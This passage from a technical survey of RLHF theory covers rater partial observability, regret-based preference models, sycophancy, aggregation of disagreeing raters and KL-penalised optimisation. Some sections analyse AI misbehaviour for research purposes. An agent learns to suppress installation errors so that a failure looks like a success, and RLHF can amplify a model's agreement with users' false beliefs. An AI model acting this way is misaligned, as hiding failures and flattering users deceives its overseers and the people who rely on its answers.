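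The NumPy example meets this condition, but the CUDA example doesn't, because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The rater's choices therefore reveal only an average of the two returns. A reward function could give a very large bonus for success with errors suppressed, offset it with a penalty for success without suppressing them, and still be consistent with every choice, but an agent trained on it would suppress errors.

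In four simulated cases where standard RLHF chose a bad policy, a version given the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three. The researchers attribute one of those successes to luck, because the rater's choices had not determined the reward. They also prove that small errors in B cause only small errors in the recovered return, provided the condition holds. Developers would still need to know roughly what each rater believes about events the rater did not see. People probably don't hold beliefs about every detail of a computer's state, so the researchers suggest modelling their expectations about the features that matter to them.

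Less of this modelling is needed when raters are better informed. In the extreme case, if a rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about its consequences, apparent and true returns are equal on average, even if the rater sees nothing. For example, a rater who knows that the agent always tries to install CUDA with errors suppressed will know that the installation failed if only the drivers appear in the log. The policy then appears to be worth 7, its true value. Lang and colleagues reasonably call this case unrealistic, since training keeps changing the policy and the rater's beliefs would have to keep up. More practical options include letting raters question the model about what it did, or paying for full information on a sample of comparisons.

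Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a learner that can't observe everything relevant to the reward. A chatbot receives a user's messages, but not the user's goals or mood. The learner has to estimate these hidden states using an imperfect model of how they change. The paper's bound on the error in the reward includes one term that shrinks as comparisons accumulate and another, caused by errors in the estimated states, that does not. The second term stays limited over a long interaction if the hidden state changes enough that its past stops mattering. A user who wants the same thing throughout a conversation would usually violate this condition, so the guarantee would not apply.

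### Total reward or regret

Raters who see everything may still judge partly by what they expect to happen next. In the robot experiments described earlier, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the total reward within each clip, known as the *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people compare *regret*, or how far each clip falls short of the best available behaviour. Write V(s) for the most total reward obtainable from state s onwards. Without randomness,

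regret = V(start) − [reward within the clip + V(end)].

One example compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not yet hit it, and in the second, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the second includes a penalty, for the scrape. The second has lower regret, and most people would presumably prefer it.

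The two readings also differ in what an agent can learn from the rater's choices. Suppose a gamble pays either some prize or −10 with equal probability, while declining it pays 0. A noiseless rater who compares partial returns ranks winning above declining and declining above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10, so the agent can't learn from these choices whether to take it. The agent can learn this from a rater who compares regret, because that rater judges the decision rather than its outcome. Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based choices always identify the best policies, given unlimited comparisons of every kind. They also found that regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did in a delivery game on a grid.

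If people do choose by regret, most RLHF systems model their choices incorrectly. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, find that this mistake is often harmless. The system learns the negative of each action's regret. The best action in every state scores zero and every other action scores less, so an agent that maximises the total still behaves optimally. Estimation errors can shift those zeros and cause problems. If some loop of actions then has a positive total, the agent can repeat it forever, and if every loop has a negative total, the agent will hurry to finish the task even when it should carry on. In 1,080 simulated runs, treating the learned scores as rewards changed performance in only 75, and the sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted the direction of the change in 73 of those.

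In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) reach a much more pessimistic result. They imagine Alice, who dislikes vegetables but picks them over ice cream for her health. An assistant that infers she enjoys vegetables will cook more of them, when she would rather have a healthier ice cream. In their formal example, an agent can reach a valuable goal only through a preparatory state with a reward of −1 per step, and after reaching the goal it must wait a long time for another chance. Raters prefer clips that end in the preparatory state to clips that end further from the goal. The standard method then learns a reward equal to V, up to a constant. An agent that maximises this learned reward stays in the preparatory state forever, where its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

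The two results are compatible. Regret compares an action with the best alternative, so an agent gains nothing by staying in a promising state. V measures how promising a state is, so an agent that receives V as its reward collects it again for every step it stays there. The harm therefore depends on whether the learned reward scores actions or states, and on whether the agent can remain in a promising state.

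The regret model also has a weakness, because it assumes that raters know the best behaviour. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give the example of a rater who wants a robot to reach some treasure and prefers to see it go left, wrongly believing that leaving the grid on the left brings it back on the right. A system with a correct model of the grid that treats the rater's beliefs as correct will infer that the rater values the left edge. Their alternative scores a clip by the reward within it plus the rater's own estimate of what will follow. The system fits the reward and the estimate separately, so a mistaken belief about the grid ends up in the estimate. They prove that this recovers the rater's goals if, among other things, the rater judges each clip by imagining one consistent future for it. *SP3O* (2026) proposes another compromise between partial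 return and regret, which also includes expected future reward.

Much of this dispute disappears in the usual case, where raters compare two complete responses to one prompt. The regret of a response is then the highest reward available for that prompt minus r(x,y). The highest available reward is the same for both responses, so it cancels and the two models predict the same choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) therefore expect the distinction to matter mainly for longer decision processes, such as conversations with several turns.

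Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people judge a partial solution by imagining how it will continue. A rater may prefer a promising start to a proof over one that leads nowhere, even though the promising start has earned no reward yet. They report that a training method based on regret improved results on mathematical reasoning and human preference benchmarks. These results support the method, but they are only indirect evidence about how raters think.

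Developers can train raters to choose as a preference model assumes, rather than look for a model that fits the raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with the delivery game. Showing people each clip's regret or partial return brought their choices closer to the corresponding model's predictions, and rewards learned from those choices led to near-optimal behaviour more often. But calculating regret or partial return requires the true reward, which developers don't have.

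Teaching people to calculate regret or partial return themselves also changed their choices. Training in regret led to better learned rewards. People trained in partial return followed that model more closely, but the reward learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly. When the researchers taught people in one game and tested them in another, the partial-return training carried over but the regret training did not, perhaps because it was tiring.

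### Sycophancy

A language model is sycophantic when it endorses a user's mistaken belief instead of correcting it. Sycophancy is a good test case because a rater may see both responses in full and still prefer the wrong one, perhaps because it seems more supportive or the rater shares the mistake. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when optimisation makes sycophancy worse.

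Let A(x,y) be 1 if response y endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. (A later section derives this.) The rate of agreement with the false belief therefore changes by

Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)],

where the covariance and the average are over responses from the reference policy. Agreement increases exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that e^(r/β) is higher on average for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. When the KL penalty is strong, this reduces to comparing the average rewards of the two groups.

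Suppose a user writes that Jacob Zuma is president, and the reference policy agrees 40% of the time. Suppose also that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time, whichever two answers they see. The odds that they choose agreement are 1.5, so training multiplies the policy's odds of agreeing by 1.5^(1/β). The agreement rate rises to 50% with β at 1, 60% with β at 0.5 and 97% with β at 0.1, so a mild bias in the ratings can make the model agree almost every time. If raters instead chose the correction 60% of the time, training with β at 0.1 would cut agreement to about 1%. Optimisation can therefore help even when raters are not very reliable, as long as they choose the better answer more often than not.

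Shapira and colleagues define the bias for a prompt as the average log-odds with which raters choose agreeing responses over correcting ones, across pairs drawn from the reference policy. If Bradley-Terry holds, the average reward favours agreement exactly when this number is positive. The reward can therefore favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if raters choose the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.28. If Bradley-Terry is only approximately true, the bias must exceed a margin that depends on the misfit before we can conclude that the reward favours agreement.

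To measure how often reward models favour agreeing with a user over correcting them, one study added a user's wrong answer or challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with publicly available reward models. The average reward favoured agreement on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more responses increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the same model before that training.

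So the reward was higher for correction on most prompts, which is some evidence that ordinary preference data are often good enough. The exact share is less certain, though, because the model was instructed to agree or to correct, and its unprompted responses might differ. The test also measured reward models rather than raters, so some of the bias may have come from fitting the models. However, Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of human preference data in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views, even after accounting for truthfulness.

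The paper also derives the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy on a prompt, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for agreeing responses whenever the user is wrong. In the Zuma example, the penalty is log 1.5, or about 0.41, which exactly cancels the raters' bias. But agreement is hard to detect reliably, since a response can endorse a belief by what it leaves out, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Changing who does the rating might be simpler. The paper conjectures that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because that person is especially likely to share the misconception. Comparing raters who wrote the prompts with raters who didn't would test this.

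*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that sustained strain may also bias raters by changing what they reward, whether or not a response agrees with anyone. It proposes an audit to detect this effect.

### Raters who are still learning

All these accounts assume that the rater has settled preferences, even if the rater's choices reflect them badly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its example is someone who tries several genres of film before discovering a taste for thrillers. A system that treats the early choices as expert judgements will recommend the wrong films.

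They compare two kinds of learner. The first kind's average shortfall from the best action goes to zero over time. A system can match this learner simply by predicting that the learner's latest action is the best one. If there is only one situation to learn about and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the system's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the bound on the learner's own. But no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of the reward function, because someone who has settled on thrillers, for example, may never reveal whether they prefer comedies to documentaries.

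The second kind of learner keeps making noisy choices. It picks each action with probability proportional to e^(κR), where R is its current estimate of the reward, which gradually approaches the true reward. A system can recover the whole reward function, up to a constant, by counting how often the learner picks each action. Early mistakes matter less as the estimates improve, and the continuing noise shows how much the learner values the second- and third-best options. Bradley-Terry can recover the size of a reward gap from inconsistent choices for the same reason.

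These results assume that a system can observe a person's actions over time and that the person receives the true reward after each action. A rater comparing chatbot answers usually gets no such feedback. Someone who prefers a confident but wrong answer about medicine may never find out that it was wrong, even after rating thousands more responses.

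## Raters who disagree: whose preferences the reward represents

Even if every rater chose exactly as they intended, preference data would mix the choices of many people, and a reward model that receives only the prompt and the response can't tell those people apart. Some of the disagreement among InstructGPT's raters probably came from differences in taste or values, but the Bradley-Terry model treats all of it as noise around a single reward.

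### One reward ranks responses by average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that, when raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted reward ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

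To see why, let p(y,y') be the share of raters who choose y over y', and suppose each response can have any reward. The loss is smallest when its derivative with respect to every reward is zero, which requires

Σ_y' σ(r(y) − r(y')) = Σ_y' p(y,y')

for each response y, counting a response's comparison with itself as a tie. The right side is y's total win rate. If one response has a higher reward than another, every term in its left-hand sum is larger, so its total win rate must be higher too.

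Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. If a colour gets a point each time a person ranks it above another colour, red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2. RLHF would therefore favour red, although three of the five like blue best. The fitted rewards are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green, so the reward model predicts that 58% of people would choose red over blue, but only 40% do.

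If the data compared only red and blue, blue would win. Adding green changes the result, even though nobody ranks it first. Everyone prefers red to green, while only three people prefer blue to green, so red gains more from being compared with green. If developers draw both options in each pair independently, red gets the higher reward only when green makes up more than a fifth of the draws. Whoever chooses which responses to compare therefore helps to decide whose preferences win. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this sensitivity to the choice of comparisons, which the earlier example of a cycle also showed, as a key limitation of RLHF.

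Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the three people who like blue best claimed to prefer green to red, red's score would fall to 4, green's would rise to 5, and blue would win with 6.

The theorem covers only the order of the rewards. That order is enough to predict which response wins if the KL penalty is negligible, but with a larger penalty the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter too. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) points out that two utility functions that rank responses identically can lead RLHF to different policies.

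### Strong preferences held by a few

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose this information has a utility of −1 for the 80% of users with high incomes, who find it a slight nuisance, and 10 for the rest. Mentioning the grant then has an average utility of 1.2, compared with zero for leaving it out. But 80% of users prefer answers that leave it out, so the reward model learns to score those higher.

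A response's Borda count is the share of responses it beats in each rater's ranking, averaged across raters. It depends only on rankings, so it ignores how much people care. Multiplying the low-income students' utilities by ten would not change their rankings, so it would not change the reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such choices, even with unlimited data.

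The fitted reward does rank responses by average utility if the differences between each person's utility and the average across people are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. This might be roughly true when people disagree about style in much the same way for every answer. The Pell Grant answers don't meet this condition because they divide people far more than other answers do.

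Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to raters. In the HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged helpfulness in half the comparisons and harmlessness in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these prompts, the model trained on harmlessness for 4%, and the model trained on both for 25%.

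Their remedy is to fit a distribution of scores for each response and rank responses by a very low point in it, which penalises responses that would score differently under the two sets of instructions. One version reduced the figure to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This is a useful safeguard when a response could cause harm, but it would be a poor rule for the Pell Grant example, where the controversial answer is the better one.

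Average utility is a debatable target. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues justify it in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) with a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi. If society's preferences over gambles obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever everyone in it is, society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't specify the weights. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that favouring the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

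### How much average utility can be lost

Noisy choices carry some information about how strong a person's preferences are, because people choose more consistently when they care more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much this information helps. They give each user their own utility between 0 and 1 for every response and assume that each user's choices follow Bradley-Terry with the same sharpness κ, although the choices pooled across users usually don't follow Bradley-Terry.

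They define the *distortion* of a training method as

(highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve) / (average utility of the policy the method produces),

in the worst case over all populations of users and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best policy.

Some distortion is unavoidable because the logistic function flattens out. Suppose κ is 5. A user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time, 49.3 points above an even split. A user with a gap of 0.1 chooses the better response 62.2% of the time, or 12.2 points above. The first user cares ten times as much but moves the pooled win rate only about four times as far.

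Now suppose that about 20% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The two groups cancel out, and every pair of responses splits 50–50. A has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others, but nothing in the win rates distinguishes it from them. If there are many responses and each user judges only one pair, no method can do better than guess. As the majority's utilities shrink and the groups are rebalanced to keep the votes even, the ratio approaches

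(κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)),

which is 2.53 at κ = 5. With two or more choices from each user, a clever method might notice which choices go together. The bound still applies to any method that gives little weight to a response that loses a majority vote against every other response, and RLHF is one of these.

The same formula turns out to be the exact distortion of Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. (A later section describes how it works.) The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. For any responses x and y, the pooled win rate satisfies

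p(x,y) − 1/2 ≤ κ(L · U(x) − ℓ · U(y)),

where U is average utility, L = 1/4 is the steepest slope of the logistic function, and ℓ = (σ(κ) − 1/2)/κ is its average slope between 0 and κ. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility. The right side, averaged over the two policies' responses, therefore can't be negative, and the best policy's average utility is at most L/ℓ times the Nash policy's. This ratio equals the expression above.

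| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.5 at κ = 5; about κ/2 when κ is large | The same |
| RLHF and DPO | Between 2.5 and 6.4 at κ = 5; at least about κ when κ is large | Can grow exponentially with κ |

The proof of the upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit uses the straight-line step twice, which squares the factor. DPO has the same results because it reaches the same policy as RLHF in this setting.

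The exponential result comes from an example with three responses. Most users value C at 1, A at 1/κ and B at 0, while a tiny minority values only B. Nearly every comparison includes C, so the rewards of A and B depend on how often each beats C. A rarely beats C because most users clearly prefer C. The minority's votes can make B beat C slightly more often than A does, which gives B a higher reward than A. The higher reward matters because the reference policy almost never produces C, and the KL limit lets the policy move freely only between A and B. RLHF therefore favors B. At κ = 5, a minority of 3% is enough, and B's average utility is 0.03 compared with 0.19 for A. At κ = 10, a minority of 0.02% is enough, and A's average utility is about 500 times B's.

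Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently. They note that Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its leaderboard may be exposed to the same problem.

These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires training comparisons that look very different from the model's own outputs. In ordinary RLHF, developers often sample the responses from the model they are about to train. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* studies this case, which Gölz and colleagues had left open. It finds that RLHF can be nearly as good on average as the best possible model when the compared responses match the model's own distribution, and that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Matching can't remove every loss, because RLHF has nothing to learn from when all votes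 split 50–50 and the policy is free to move anywhere. But the result suggests that exponential failure is more a problem with old or borrowed datasets than with RLHF in general.

### Whether a reward can respect majorities

We might ask only that the reward agree with the majority on every pair. This is weaker than the triangle condition for Bradley-Terry because the reward only has to order the responses correctly. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that when there are no ties, such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. They also show that three of the responses in any longer cycle form a cycle themselves.

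Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person has a consistent ranking. If a third of people rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. When Liu and colleagues randomly sampled the shares of people holding each of the six possible rankings, about 6% of the samples produced a cycle.

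With many responses, cycles become almost certain. Suppose three raters each rank all the responses at random. Any given triple of responses forms a cycle with probability 1/18, and triples that share no responses are independent. We can divide 300 responses into 100 such triples, so the chance of at least one cycle is above 99%. Liu and colleagues prove that this chance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This holds even if some responses tend to rank higher than others, provided their underlying weights differ only within fixed limits.

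This limit on the weights rules out the ordinary situation in which most possible responses are obviously bad and everyone ranks them below the few good ones. The theorem also concerns whether any cycle exists, and a single cycle among hundreds of mediocre responses would do little harm. The Chatbot Arena votes discussed earlier are better evidence of the size of the problem, and their cyclic part was small.

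The colour example has no cycle, yet RLHF still overrules the majority. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why the method works well in practice when it can fail in such a simple case. They point out that usually no more than one person labels each pair. Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, and a response's Borda count is the number of other responses it beats. A response that beats all the others must have the highest count, so RLHF gives it the highest reward.

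This explains less than it seems to, because each pair's "majority" is now one person. Suppose a different random member of a large population, split as in the colour example, judges each pair of colours. Blue wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, and red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. The other 24% of the time, the three labels form a cycle. RLHF follows the recorded votes, but those votes favour red slightly more often than blue, the colour most people like best. A real reward model also generalises across similar prompts, which probably brings back some of the averaging that single labels avoid.

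When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues also suggest replacing the votes with a single label for the majority's choice. The reward then ranks responses by how many majority votes they win (the Copeland rule), and blue wins with two. The drawback is that a 51–49 vote counts as much as a unanimous one. Majority labels would not help the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that standard RLHF fails their test of fairness between groups.

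### When the reward overrules everyone

If every rater prefers one response to another, a reward model should at least score the preferred response higher. Borda count always does this when each rater's ranking is consistent. But a real reward model can't give each response an arbitrary score, because it has to calculate scores from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that this restriction can lead a reward model to score one response above another even when every rater prefers the other.

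They study linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features. Suppose the features are detail and accuracy, and three responses have these scores:

| Response | Detail | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Seventy per cent of raters value detail and accuracy equally, so they rank A over B over C. The other 30 per cent dislike detail and don't care about accuracy, so they rank C over B over A. The best Bradley-Terry fit has equal gaps between A and B and between B and C. The only linear reward that matches these gaps gives detail a weight of about 0.58 and accuracy a weight of zero.

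Adding a near-copy of each response barely changes the fit. Suppose the copy of C has slightly less detail (−0.01) and slightly more accuracy (0.02). Both groups prefer this copy to C, the first because the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of detail and the second because it has less detail. The reward model still gives it a lower score than C.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how a reward model can misrank a pair of responses even when all raters agree on which is better. When raters disagree about other pairs, a large reward gap in either direction increases the loss, which limits how large the model's weights can be. Within that limit, training prioritizes the comparisons that affect the loss most. The two responses in the unanimous comparison are nearly identical, so misranking them barely increases the loss.

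Ge and colleagues show that the problem affects a wide range of convex loss functions, so replacing the logistic loss with another common one doesn't help. If a linear reward can agree with the majority on every pair, fitting the reward to majority choices will produce one that does. But no linear rule that uses only majority choices can guarantee that the reward respects unanimous preferences. Their rule meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the response with the most majority wins among those a linear reward could put there, and the ranking never contradicts a unanimous preference. But the rule is a voting procedure and would be hard to fit into ordinary reward-model training.

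More flexible reward models don't remove the problem either. Hollender and Kraiczy construct examples of failure for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width with bounded weights. The polynomial examples need more responses as the degree rises, because a model flexible enough to give every response its own score would avoid the problem.

Hollender and Kraiczy's fix keeps the loss but changes the comparison data. If the differences between paired responses point equally often in every direction of feature space and all have the same length, then, under some further assumptions, a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including on pairs nobody compared, though it can still contradict majorities. Real responses aren't distributed this evenly, so developers would have to select or reweight their data. Unanimity is also rare among large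 groups of raters, so they apply the idea mainly to training on a few written principles, treating each principle as a voter. A response that is both more helpful and less toxic than another should then get the higher reward.

### Richer representations

A reward model's features also determine which disagreements it can detect. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* studies a reward calculated from an internal representation of the prompt and response. It splits the reward's excess loss, relative to a model with the exact pooled win rates, into two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from treating different responses as identical. The *agreement cost* comes from preferences that no single reward can reproduce, even after the representation has merged some responses.

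Raters' preferences can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. If the representation can't distinguish A from C, A's two-thirds share against B and C's one-third average to an even split. A constant reward fits that split perfectly, so there is no agreement loss, but the representation has discarded the raters' preferences, which is an embedding loss. If the representation distinguishes all three, the embedding loss disappears and the cycle produces an agreement loss of the same size.

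In experiments on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, richer representations reduced the embedding loss but increased the agreement cost, and a representation of intermediate size often had the lowest total. The advantage of intermediate sizes presumably comes from limited data or imperfect training. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, a richer representation would do at least as well, because it can reproduce any reward that a coarser version of it allows. The decomposition is still useful for diagnosis, because a larger network can reduce only the embedding loss.

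### What extra information can restore

Developers could recover much of the lost information if they knew more about who made each choice. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) divide users into types and aim for the policy that maximises average reward across them. Even minimal information about the raters improves the result, and feedback from every type on each comparison is enough to learn the best policy, given enough data. But they prove that no loss function for methods like DPO, which train the policy directly, can both guarantee this and use data efficiently.

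If developers could estimate each person's utilities separately, they would have to choose openly how to combine them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, when everyone's utility is linear in the same features, maximising average utility is a linear optimisation problem, and developers can add limits on the harm to any person or group. They also consider choosing one person at random and following that person's preferences. Under this rule, unlike under Borda count, nobody can gain by lying about their preferences, but average utility can be far below the maximum.

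How long people take to choose also gives information about their preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model of decisions in psychology. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches b in favour of one, then chooses it. The evidence drifts at a rate v, equal to the difference in utility between the options. The person chooses the first option with probability σ(2bv), so the choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry model, but people with strong preferences also tend to decide faster.

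Response times could resolve the 50–50 votes in the distortion example. With κ = 5, the minority who value only A would take, on average, about 40% as long as the others to decide, so the quick votes mostly favour A even though the totals are tied. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time that makes the average weighted choice equal the average difference in utility, however utilities vary across the population. They estimate b from the fastest responses. With enough anonymous raters, one choice from each is sufficient.

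The method assumes that everyone has the same b, and so the same choice sharpness. If b varied, a cautious rater with strong preferences would look like a hasty rater who barely cares. Reading time could be a bigger problem for language models, since a rater may spend two minutes reading a pair of long answers and only a few seconds deciding between them. The researchers discuss corrections for both problems, but they tested the method on simulated data and on an experiment in which people chose between rewards available at different times. Standard preference datasets for language models don't yet include response times.

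## From a reward to a trained model: optimisation with a KL penalty

Once developers have chosen a reward, regardless of whom it represents, the goal of RLHF is to find the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. This problem has a closed-form solution, so we can distinguish the optimal policy from the one that training produces.

### The optimal policy

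For each prompt x, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β).

The sum Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

If we substitute this for the reward in the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel and leave

β log Z(x) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π*).

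The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially this proof. (The rearranged formula for the reward is also the starting point of DPO.)

The three answers about the South African president had rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the reference policy usually gives the worst one:

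| Answer | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Jacob Zuma | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Names Cyril Ramaphosa | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Names Ramaphosa and advises checking | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At β = 1, the unscaled weights are 0.6, 0.3e ≈ 0.82 and 0.1e² ≈ 0.74, and dividing by their sum gives the fourth column. Even with perfect optimisation, the best answer is not the most likely one. A policy that always gave the best answer would receive a reward of 2 and a penalty of log 10 ≈ 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The unchanged model scores 0.50, and the optimal policy scores 0.77.

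The optimum does guarantee something weaker. For any reward threshold, the chance of a response scoring above it never falls. This is the exact form of the result from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* mentioned earlier. In the example, the chance of a reward of at least 1 rises from 0.40 to 0.72 at β = 1, and to 0.93 at β = 0.5. Individual good responses can still lose probability to better ones, as the plain Ramaphosa answer does when β falls to 0.5.

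### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of the best answer against the Zuma answer are 1 to 6. At β = 1, the reward multiplies these odds by e² ≈ 7.4, which makes the best answer slightly more likely than the Zuma answer. Halving β squares the multiplier, which is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice.

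This reading helps explain why the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Korbak and colleagues stress that without the penalty, a model asked for a poem would write the same poem every time, even if the reward and the search for good responses were perfect. They cite earlier work on translation, summarisation and dialogue in which training on reward alone made text less fluent and varied.

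The Bayesian reading also distinguishes defining the wrong posterior from defining the right one but failing to reach it. Developers can approximate the posterior without reinforcement learning. For instance, if the only requirement is that a chatbot never curses, they can sample from the reference policy and discard any response that contains a curse.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that the penalty, rather than reward maximisation, accounts for RLHF's success, because reward maximisation degenerates without it, while methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. Later evidence makes the claim about degeneration look too strong. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several recent projects that improved performance by dropping the penalty. *CARE-RFT* (2026) reports that dropping it produced larger gains on a mathematics benchmark, although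 keeping it preserved the model's factual accuracy and the calibration of its confidence. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance from the reference often has much the same effect as an explicit penalty.

The Bayesian reading does not explain what value β should take. In ordinary Bayesian inference, a model of how the data arose determines how strong the evidence is, but here developers choose that strength by setting β. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such settings.

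They also list an empirical pattern that it doesn't explain: during RLHF, expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, have since derived the exact gain in expected reward at the optimum,

β · [D_KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + D_KL(π_ref ‖ π*)].

This result agrees with the square-root rule near the reference policy, although they present it as disproving the rule. If the rewards of the reference policy's responses have standard deviation s, the formula gives a gain of about s√(2 · KL) for small changes, and exactly s√(2 · KL) if the rewards are normally distributed. In the example at β = 1, the approximation gives a gain of 0.52, and the true gain is 0.56. So the optimum does produce the square-root pattern, at least for modest amounts of training.

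### Reweighting what the model can already say

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that increases with its reward, so a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero however high its reward. Giving it any probability would make the KL divergence infinite.

Taken literally, this rules out almost nothing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that a language model normally gives some probability to every finite sequence of tokens. In practice, a response matters only if it is likely enough to be sampled. A training run that samples a few dozen responses to each prompt will probably never produce one with a probability of one in a million.

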